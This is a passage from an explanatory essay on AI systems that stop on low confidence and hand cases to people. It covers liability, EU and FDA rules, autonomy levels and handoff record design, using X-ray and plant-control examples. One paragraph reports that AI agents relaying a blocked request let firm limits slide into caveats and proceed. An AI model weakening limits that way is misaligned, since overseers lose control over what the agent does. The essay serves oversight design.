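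When a system fails to stop when it should, there is no handoff to argue about. For example, software might wrongly report "no collapse" on an X-ray with a confidence score of 0.97, and the radiologist on duty would never see the image. Under the earlier cost rule, the hospital had decided in advance to accept a 3% risk of error on such images. That may have been a sensible decision, but the hospital made it and has to explain it to the patient. If images that score 0.97 turn out to be right only 80% of the time, the developer also has to explain the discrepancy.

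### Moral crumple zones

The main objection to the argument for transfer is that people apply it when its premises are false. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person closest to a failure can take the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

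Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators had the task but, as Elish points out, too little information and authority to correct the problem, so it was unfair to hold them mainly responsible.

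Air France Flight 447 is closer to a confidence halt. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, handed control to the pilots. The plane stalled and crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. In theory, the pilots had enough time to recover, since the plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the handoff, but they had poor information. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct the stall by lowering the nose. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through the controls.

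Elish partly blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handoff then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot appears to have failed. A hospital could make the same mistake by checking only that its software sent the alert on time.

Sometimes the computer or the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became public. Elish's article covers public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A few famous accidents are good evidence that moral crumple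 zones exist, but they can't show how common they are.

A recipient with real control must still answer for negligence. If a radiologist accepts one X-ray on a quiet afternoon and signs the report without opening the image, a badly chosen confidence threshold does not excuse her. Her fault does not reduce the hospital's, because both can be negligent.

The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to separate the system's failure from the driver's. A self-driving Uber test car hit her after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber's software had disabled the car maker's safety features, and accident investigators reported that Uber had not designed the system to alert the safety driver. The system therefore failed to halt while a person was behind the wheel. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary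 published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that the driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

Htin attributes her distraction to vigilance decrement, the decline in attention that comes with watching a reliable system for a long time. This is a good reason to blame a company that relies on one person's attention for hours, but a weaker defence for someone who chooses to watch a show. Vigilance decrement also applies less to a person who takes over halted cases, because an alert gives that person a specific task at a specific moment. It applies in full when the system should halt but doesn't, because no alert comes.

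### Does telling doctors they are responsible help?

Some people think the recipient should bear full responsibility because they expect this to make doctors more careful. Liu and Wu tested this in an online experiment with 96 licensed physicians between December 2025 and January 2026 (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*). Each physician diagnosed ten written cases. After giving a first answer to each case, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer. The groups differed only in how the researchers described and displayed responsibility.

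| Responsibility | Final diagnoses right |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, while reminders at the moment of disagreement raised it by 12.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell when responsibility was shared equally. That drop could be due to chance, but those physicians' confidence matched their accuracy clearly less well than in the group given no statement. Physicians in both the reminder and equal-sharing groups revised their answers more often than those given no statement, so greater willingness to revise alone cannot explain why the reminder group did so much better than the equal-sharing group.

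Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them faced a real lawsuit or an injured patient. The AI also gave advice on every case, so the experiment did not test what happens when the AI halts. The results are still evidence that a sentence in the hospital's rules will not make the physician who takes over a case more careful. A prompt that appears when her reading differs from the software's provisional one may do more.

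### What stays with the developer and the hospital

The developer built the confidence score, so it is responsible for its claims about the score. It should have tested whether higher scores go with fewer errors, published how the software performs on particular groups of patients, and disclosed the kinds of images on which the score stays high when the answer is wrong. The developer keeps these responsibilities after the handoff to the radiologist at 14:09, because she could not have tested the score herself.

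The hospital is responsible for the threshold, for checking that the developer's results hold for its own patients, and for having enough qualified people to take over. It also decides whether to keep using the software after an audit finds errors. The hospital and the developer share responsibility for some problems. When a new scanner produces images unlike those in the training data, only the hospital knows about the scanner, but the developer can better predict how the images will affect the software's results.

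In October 2026, the American Medical Association released a framework that assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Under this framework, the radiologist would have no responsibility for the threshold if managers chose it without her, but she would have some if she sat on the committee that chose 0.95. She would also take on some if she noticed over several months that the software was missing small collapses and told no one, because she would have known about the risk and been able to act on it. The framework is not binding, and it does not specify how much weight each factor should have.

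Contracts can change who pays a claim without changing who was at fault. In Utah, Doctronic agreed to cover certain claims against state agencies, but patients kept their right to sue.

### The EU's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that provide high-risk AI systems and for organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's X-ray software.

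*Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret, disregard, or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

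A person has to trigger this stop. Article 14 does not require a system to stop by itself when its confidence is low, and it sets no deadline for someone to take over. It addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it, although a doctor can know about the bias and still follow a wrong answer. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but the article has no such rule for medical readings.

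The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the hospital itself to use the software according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence and authority are two of the conditions a recipient has to meet. "Support" could include enough time and a deputy on call, but the article does not spell this out, and it leaves deployers some freedom to organise their own resources. It is therefore uncertain whether a hospital breaks the law by assigning one radiologist to sixty halts an hour.

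A regulator can fine an organisation that breaks these rules. Agent Liability EU, an online guide for deployers, puts the maximum fine for most violations at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The two articles do not determine who must compensate an injured patient.

### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, does deal with compensation, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A patient may struggle to prove how a neural network went wrong, so the Directive eases the burden of proof. Htin explains that if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to show how the AI caused the harm, the court must presume the link, though the developer can try to rebut it. The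 patient still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

How the Directive applies when a system gives a wrong answer instead of halting is unsettled. Its test is whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the developer accurately stated that 3% of answers with a confidence score of 0.97 would be wrong, one wrong answer would be weak evidence of a defect. A patient would have a much stronger claim if 20% of such answers were wrong.

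The hospital may also come under the Directive, which, according to Agent Liability EU, can apply to deployers who substantially modify an AI system. Whether a hospital's lowering of the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 counts as a substantial modification probably depends on whether the manufacturer had allowed for that setting. A claim that the radiologist herself was negligent is a separate matter under national law.

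A survey published by the World Health Organization's European office in November 2025 found that only four countries had liability standards for errors by AI in healthcare, according to *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review.

### American guidance on decision support

In the United States, the main federal text on advice from medical software covers a different question. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026) explains when a program that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The program has to meet four criteria:

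- It does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The hospital's software fails the criterion on images, so it is a medical device whether or not it hands over uncertain cases. A program that only reads patients' notes and advises a doctor on every case might be exempt. It presumably would not be exempt if it answered by itself when its confidence was above a threshold, because no professional would review those answers.

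The FDA also plans not to enforce its device rules against an otherwise exempt program that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review pointed out that the first version of the guidance, issued on 6 January, did not explain how the agency would decide whether only one option is appropriate. The agency replaced that version on 29 January.

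Urgency also affects whether the FDA enforces its device rules against a program. It would not enforce them against one that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from factors such as weight and smoking, but it would if the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the agency now considers time pressure mainly under the criterion on independent review, because professionals without time to weigh other information are more prone to automation bias. A person who has only seconds to take over after a system halts faces a similar problem. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and whether a program counts as a device does not determine whether a doctor, a hospital or a developer is liable for a particular injury.

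### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as AI systems become more autonomous. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale for this in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples below apply the scale to the hypothetical hospital.

| Level | Name | Example |
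|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the patient's earlier X-rays |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests "no collapse" to the radiologist |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares a report and files it after she approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It files a report by itself when the score is at least 0.95 |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It plans follow-up scans and changes the plan as results arrive |

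The level applies to one task and action in one workflow, so the same program can operate at several levels. At this hospital, the software works at A3 above the threshold, and a halt moves the case down to A1. The Utah pilot would rise from A2 to A3 when doctors began reviewing renewals after they reached the pharmacy instead of before. Liu and Liu call the move from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary, because the system may then act without a person approving each case.

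For A2, Liu and Liu require approval that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A radiologist who approves sixty prepared reports in an hour can hardly be informed about each, so the hospital might be running an A3 system while calling it A2. Liu and Liu also propose that each organisation record what the system may do and under what conditions, and link that permission to evidence from the place where the system will be used.

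The scale shows who has the authority to act, which is only one of the four meanings of responsibility. A hospital that knows its software works at A3 still does not know who must compensate a patient. Nobody has yet shown that two hospitals would assign the same system to the same level. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether hospitals would agree, the work involved, and the effects on care.

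### Separate duties for developer and deployer

Htin takes up the question of liability through the law of negligence. His starting point is a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B<P\times L$$

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. For the sixty halts, the precaution is to have colleagues read the 40 images that the radiologist has no time for. At the costs used earlier, 20 for a review and 1,000 for a wrong reading, this would cost 800. If it brought the error rate for all sixty back from 10% to 3%, it would prevent 4.2 errors, worth 4,200. The hospital would then be negligent not to arrange it, unless keeping those colleagues available cost more than another 3,400.

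Htin argues that courts struggle to use the formula for AI because nobody has defined what precautions to expect. He proposes separate duties for deployers and developers. Deployers would have to design the work around human limits, show when a case lies outside the system's training data, and train staff for failures as well as normal operation. Developers would have to show that they followed a recognised risk-management standard. If they could not, courts would presume negligence after an unexplained injury. Both would monitor the system in use and report failures.

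The division suits a confidence halt because it makes the hospital responsible for staffing the handoff and the developer responsible for building a usable signal. Its weakness is that it protects developers who follow a standard. A company could complete every step of a risk-management process and still sell software whose confidence score ranks cases badly. To close this gap, a court could also ask for the results of testing the threshold on new cases.

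Htin prefers negligence to strict liability partly because he expects strict liability to discourage innovation. The EU has chosen strict liability for manufacturers of defective products. A developer selling the same software in the United States and the EU could therefore win a US negligence case by showing it took reasonable care, but lose in the EU over the same error if a court found the software defective.

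## What the handoff record must contain

A handoff record has three uses, and a record designed for one tends to be poor for the others. At 14:02 the radiologist needed only enough information to read one X-ray quickly. If the patient later complains about the wait, an investigator will want to know who was responsible for the case at each minute. The hospital will need thousands of similar records to judge whether 0.95 is still a good threshold.

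A complete log suits an investigator but is too long for the person taking over. It might hold every alert, both class probabilities and all the software's error messages, and the radiologist would spend longer reading it than reading the X-ray. At the distillation column, reading a long log could use up the minutes the operator has left. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the information needed to control a machine not be so excessive that it overloads the operator. UN Regulation 157 similarly requires a car to suspend any display the driver was using for something else as soon as it issues a takeover demand, according to the copy of its text at MarkLines, an automotive information service.

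Two other conflicts are less obvious. The radiologist would prefer a sentence such as "X-rayed lying down because the patient could not stand", while staff who review the threshold would prefer a code, because they can count codes. And if the hospital hides the provisional reading from the radiologist until she has recorded her own, the log has to include that reading before her screen shows it.

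A hospital can resolve most of this by storing one full record and showing each reader a part of it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on AI agents that pause when they cannot confirm a condition for acting, recommends that the part shown to the recipient state what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the person has to decide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the original task, word for word, and a next step clearly labelled as a suggestion.

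The record should also state firm limits explicitly. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how these limits weaken when one AI agent summarises a blocked request for another, which sees the summary but not the full policy. Under the study's baseline rule, an explicit block makes the receiving agent choose a permitted fallback, but a caveat does not stop it. A hurried doctor may well proceed despite a caveat too. If the ward must not discharge a patient before the reading, the message should be "do not discharge", because "reading pending" could be mistaken for a formality.

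### Evidence from doctors' shift changes

The best evidence that the structure of a briefing matters comes from hospital shift changes. I-PASS is a checklist for doctors handing over patients. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver, who restates the case.

Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS checklist in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. As *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* explains, the programmes combined the checklist with measures for putting it into practice, so the reductions cannot be attributed to the five headings alone. A comparison of errors before and after a change can also include the effects of other improvements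 made in the same period.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs from before the I-PASS intervention and up to 18 months after it. Eight of the nine handoff elements tracked improved and stayed better. But the rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots did not change statistically significantly. Those outcomes have many causes besides a poor handoff, so the study may have missed a small benefit. Still, a hospital cannot assume that well-completed records mean safer patients, and it has to measure errors separately.

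### The file written before the software goes live

Much of what an investigator needs is the same for every halt, so the hospital can write it down once. For the hypothetical hospital, the threshold file might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software and use | Version 4.2; adult chest X-rays only |
| Score | Probability of the likelier reading, recalibrated on this hospital's X-rays |
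| Threshold | 0.95 |
| Reasons | A wrong reading costs 1,000 and a review 20; the radiologist misreads 3% of halted cases |
| Test | 5,000 new X-rays; the software answered 2,000 and got 24 wrong |
| Error bound | Below 1.7% of answers, with 95% confidence |
| Missed disease | Wrongly cleared 2 of 400 patients with a collapse; below 1.6%, with 95% confidence |
| Subgroups | Older scanner: 7 of 200 answers wrong; other scanners: 17 of 1,800 |
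| Expected halts | 48 of 80 X-rays a day; the radiologists can read 60 |
| Recipients | Chest radiologist on duty, then a named deputy |
| If nobody accepts | Call the deputy after 15 minutes and the head of radiology after 25 |
| Changes | Only by the radiology safety committee, after a test on new cases |

The record gives the reasons for the threshold so that people can challenge them. A manager who wants to lower the threshold to 0.90 can see which number would have to change, and a committee that learns the radiologist misreads 10% of halted cases will know that the 0.95 threshold is out of date.

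The hospital may need to act on the subgroup results before the software goes live. On the older scanner, 3.5% of answers were wrong, so an answer costs 35 on average, compared with 50 for a handoff. But this is based on only 200 answers, and the true error rate could be as high as 6.5%, which would raise the average cost of an answer to 65. The hospital could reasonably send every X-ray from that scanner to a radiologist until it has tested more of them.

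The record must name the people who receive the handoff. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It asks instead for the reviewer's name and authority to decide, the trigger for intervention and the route for escalation.

When the committee changes the threshold, it should keep the file containing the old one. If an X-ray scored 0.93, the system would halt under one threshold and answer under another. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) describes a dashboard for checking what an AI model proposes to do with electron microscope images. The dashboard handles this problem by storing the threshold in force with each of the supervisor's decisions.

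### The stated reason for a halt

A halt record needs one field for what triggered the halt and another for why the score was low. The trigger is a fact the software can log, such as a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.95. A short list of codes can cover the possible triggers: low score, unreadable image, excluded patient and manual stop. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, has similar codes for insufficient evidence, conflicting policies and the limits of an agent's authority.

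Any reason the record gives for a low score is usually a guess. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that a second AI agent summarise the first one's "thinking process" for the person taking over, and presents this summary as an audit trail from the failure to its cause. But if a language model writes the summary, it may give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the score. For example, a radiologist who reads "no earlier X-ray for comparison" may go looking for an old image when the low score was actually caused by a fold of skin in the current one.

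Staff can test some explanations for a low confidence score. If the record lists a missing earlier X-ray as the cause, they can add the X-ray and run the same version of the software again. If the score stays at 0.81, that counts against the explanation, while a rise to 0.96 supports it, though any extra image might have had the same effect. Until someone has run such a test, the record should mark the explanation as unverified.

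### Acceptance as a recorded event

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, argues that a handoff should be "a protocol rather than a button labeled 'human review'". In CHAP, a person ending a shift proposes a handoff, and the software reassigns the tasks only after the next person accepts it. The proposal and the acceptance both stay on record.

The record must show that the recipient is a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a system for managing blood glucose that escalates any recommendation scoring below 0.7. The system first sends the recommendation, the safety concern, the score and a more cautious alternative to a "caregiver", another AI agent that decides whether to involve a human clinician. A log entry reading "escalated to caregiver" would therefore not show that a person had looked at the patient's case.

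The record needs separate times for when the alert was sent, displayed and silenced, and for when the recipient accepted the case. The recipient also needs a way to decline and give a reason, such as "in a biopsy until 15:00". Otherwise, nobody reading the record can tell whether a radiologist was busy or ignored the alert. As in the last step of I-PASS, the software could prompt the recipient to restate the task in one line before it records the acceptance. This takes a few seconds and makes it harder to accept dozens of cases just by clicking.

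### A complete record for the X-ray

The middle column below is a full record of the halt at 14:02. The last column shows what someone would still have to find out if the software had stored only "Low confidence, please review".

| Field | Full record | Unknown from the short message |
|---|---|---|
| Time of halt | 14:02 | How long the patient has waited |
| Case | X-ray 48213, ward 5; breathless since morning | Which patient, and what the ward wants to know |
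| Software | Version 4.2 | Whether the hospital had tested this version |
| Score and threshold | 0.81; 0.95 | How far the score fell short |
| Trigger | Low score | Whether to read the image or retake it |
| Explanation | Faint line at the edge of the left lung (unverified) | What may have confused the software |
| Missing data | Earlier X-ray, held at another hospital | Whether anyone could supply something useful |
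| Actions taken | No report filed; ward told "no reading yet, do not discharge" | Whether the ward believes the X-ray is normal |
| Time remaining | Accept by 14:17, or the software calls the deputy | How urgent the case is |
| Tentative answer | "No collapse"; hidden until the radiologist records her reading | Whether it influenced her |
| Recipient | Dr Lind, chest radiologist on duty | Who should respond |
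| Alert displayed | 14:05 | Whether the alert reached her |
| Accepted | 14:09: "Chest X-ray, ward 5, query collapse" | Who has the case now |
| Decision | 14:13: no collapse; report signed | How the case ended |
| Outcome | Day 30: no collapse on later scans | Whether she was right |
| Halt needed? | No; the tentative answer was right | Whether the threshold is too strict |

Dr Lind's screen needs to show only the case, the trigger, the missing data, the actions taken and the time remaining. The explanation should probably stay hidden along with the tentative answer, because it would draw her eye to one part of the image before she had looked at the rest.

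### A complete record for the column

Suppose that the cold rain began at 03:10, so that the controller halted a minute later with the liquid at 52%.

| Field | Full record |
|---|---|
| Time of halt | 03:11 |
| Case | Column 3; bottom level 52% and rising |
| Software | Controller version 2.7 |
| Score and threshold | 0.84; 0.90 |
| Trigger | Low score |
| Explanation | Column cooling faster than in any training run (unverified) |
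| Missing data | None; all sensors responding |
| Actions taken | Simpler controller has both valves; level now rising one point a minute, not two |
| Time remaining | Accept by 03:27; automatic shutdown expected at 03:39 |
| Tentative answer | Shown as a suggestion: raise the steam valve from 48% to 50% |
| Recipient | M. Hale, duty operator; deputy is the shift supervisor |
| Alarm silenced | 03:13 |
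| Accepted | 03:16: "I have the level and both valves" |
| Decision | 03:18: steam valve set to 56% |
| Outcome | Level peaked at 69% at 03:28; no shutdown |
| Halt needed? | Yes; in a simulator, 50% steam led to a shutdown |

The message "Low confidence, please review" alone would be more dangerous here than in the hospital. Hale would not know whether the AI, the simpler controller or nothing was controlling the valves. If he assumed the AI was still in control, he might watch for ten minutes to see whether it recovered. He also would not know that he had to accept the handoff by 03:27. An investigator with only that message and the time the alarm was silenced might conclude that he took control at 03:13, three minutes before he did.

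The last field is harder to fill in for a plant. Another radiologist can look at the same X-ray a month later, but once Hale had moved the valve, nobody could observe what the controller's own setting would have done. Engineers have to replay the event on a simulator, and the accuracy of their answer depends on how well the simulator models cold rain.

### Using the records to correct the threshold

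A halt can be the right choice even if it later proves needless. At a score of 0.81, the cost rule called for a handoff, whatever the outcome. The "halt needed?" field is therefore useful mainly when many cases are examined together. If 97% of the tentative answers scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 proved right, the scores in that range are too low and the hospital is probably halting too often. The hospital should base that figure on outcomes or second readings where it can, because the recipient may be wrong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* similarly advises against retraining software blindly on every human decision.

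Counting the codes can show that halts have a cause other than the threshold. CHAP treats the abstention rate as a signal that tools are missing, policies are unclear or limits are badly set. Suppose the X-ray software begins to halt on 70 images a day instead of the expected 48, and nearly all of the extra 22 lack an earlier X-ray. Staff should suspect the link to the image archive. Lowering the threshold would clear the backlog without fixing the fault.

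With *Spatial Action Review*'s dashboard, supervisors can collect the image regions on which handoffs failed and test a revised model on the same questions. This is a good way to check whether a known fault is gone, but the hospital still needs new cases to test the threshold. It also needs a short entry with the score, threshold and version for every X-ray that the software answered by itself, because missed halts don't appear in the halt records.

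At 48 halts a day, the hospital will collect about 17,500 records a year, and most will go unread. That is acceptable for entries that a program can summarise, because someone has to open an individual record only after a complaint, an accident or an audit. But it is a serious failure if the recipient doesn't read the briefing. Compliance has been hard to maintain even with I-PASS. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Software can fill in most fields, so the hospital's task is to keep the briefing short and drop any line that recipients never use. To test the rest of the record, someone who was not involved can pick a halted case from last month and try to work out who was responsible for it at each minute.

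### The recorder in automated cars

UN rules already require automated cars to carry a recorder for this purpose, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares it to an aircraft's black box. The recorder stores time-stamped flags that show, among other things, whether the system was in control, whether it prompted a person to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. An investigator can use these flags to establish who was in control at each moment without a recording of the whole drive.

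The flags work only if everyone defines them the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, regulators had to amend Regulation 157 because one flag marked the abandonment of a lane change "procedure" when they meant the "manoeuvre". A hospital could have the same trouble if some staff took "accepted" to mean opening the image. The UN's vehicle regulators endorsed general guidance on these recorders in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*. A working group has since moved that guidance into annexes of a planned regulation on automated driving.

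Recorders also make it easier to blame the person who took over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working party agreed the data could serve other purposes, including liability, but that this was not the primary goal. That agreement may not help a driver much once the data exist. If a log shows only a takeover request and no response from the driver, the driver seems to have failed, however little time there was. Elish made the same criticism of autopilots that meet their standard by handing over on time.

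Recording the organisation's part in the event gives the recipient some protection. Hale's log shows that he silenced an alarm and took three more minutes to accept, which might look like negligence, but the "accept by 03:27" entry shows that he had 11 minutes to spare. If the controller had waited until the level was 79%, the same field would have shown that he had only 30 seconds, suggesting that the designers were at fault. Recording the number of cases already waiting would similarly protect the radiologist with sixty halts in an hour. Recipients should be able to see their own records and add comments.

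The handoff record doesn't help if managers can quietly alter the log or the threshold. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any change to their installed software or its configuration, presumably including a new threshold.

### What EU law requires people to log

The EU's AI Act requires much less detail than the records above contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from physical features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not specifically require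 X-ray software to record the score, the threshold or the time when a named person accepted the case.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers such as the hospital. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

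The European Union's amending law of July 2026 removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including those on logs, to the Machinery Regulation, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation already has two logging rules.

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
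| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs under the provider's or deployer's control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| Machinery Regulation, self-changing control systems | Data on safety-related decisions by safety software | One year after collection |
| Machinery Regulation, all control systems | Interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after the software's upload |

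The two machinery logs exist only to show an authority, on request, that a machine meets the rules. A plant that wants to correct its threshold should therefore plan a separate record rather than rely on these logs. By comparison, the Utah pilot's monthly reports go to the state whether or not the state requests them.

Six months is too short for some medical uses. If skin-check software misses a melanoma that is discovered the following year, the hospital could already have deleted the score and software version it needs to explain the error. Article 26 requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, which supports keeping such logs longer, although data protection law may set limits. Once staff have added the outcome, the hospital could delete the patient's details and keep the score, threshold, software version, times and outcome.
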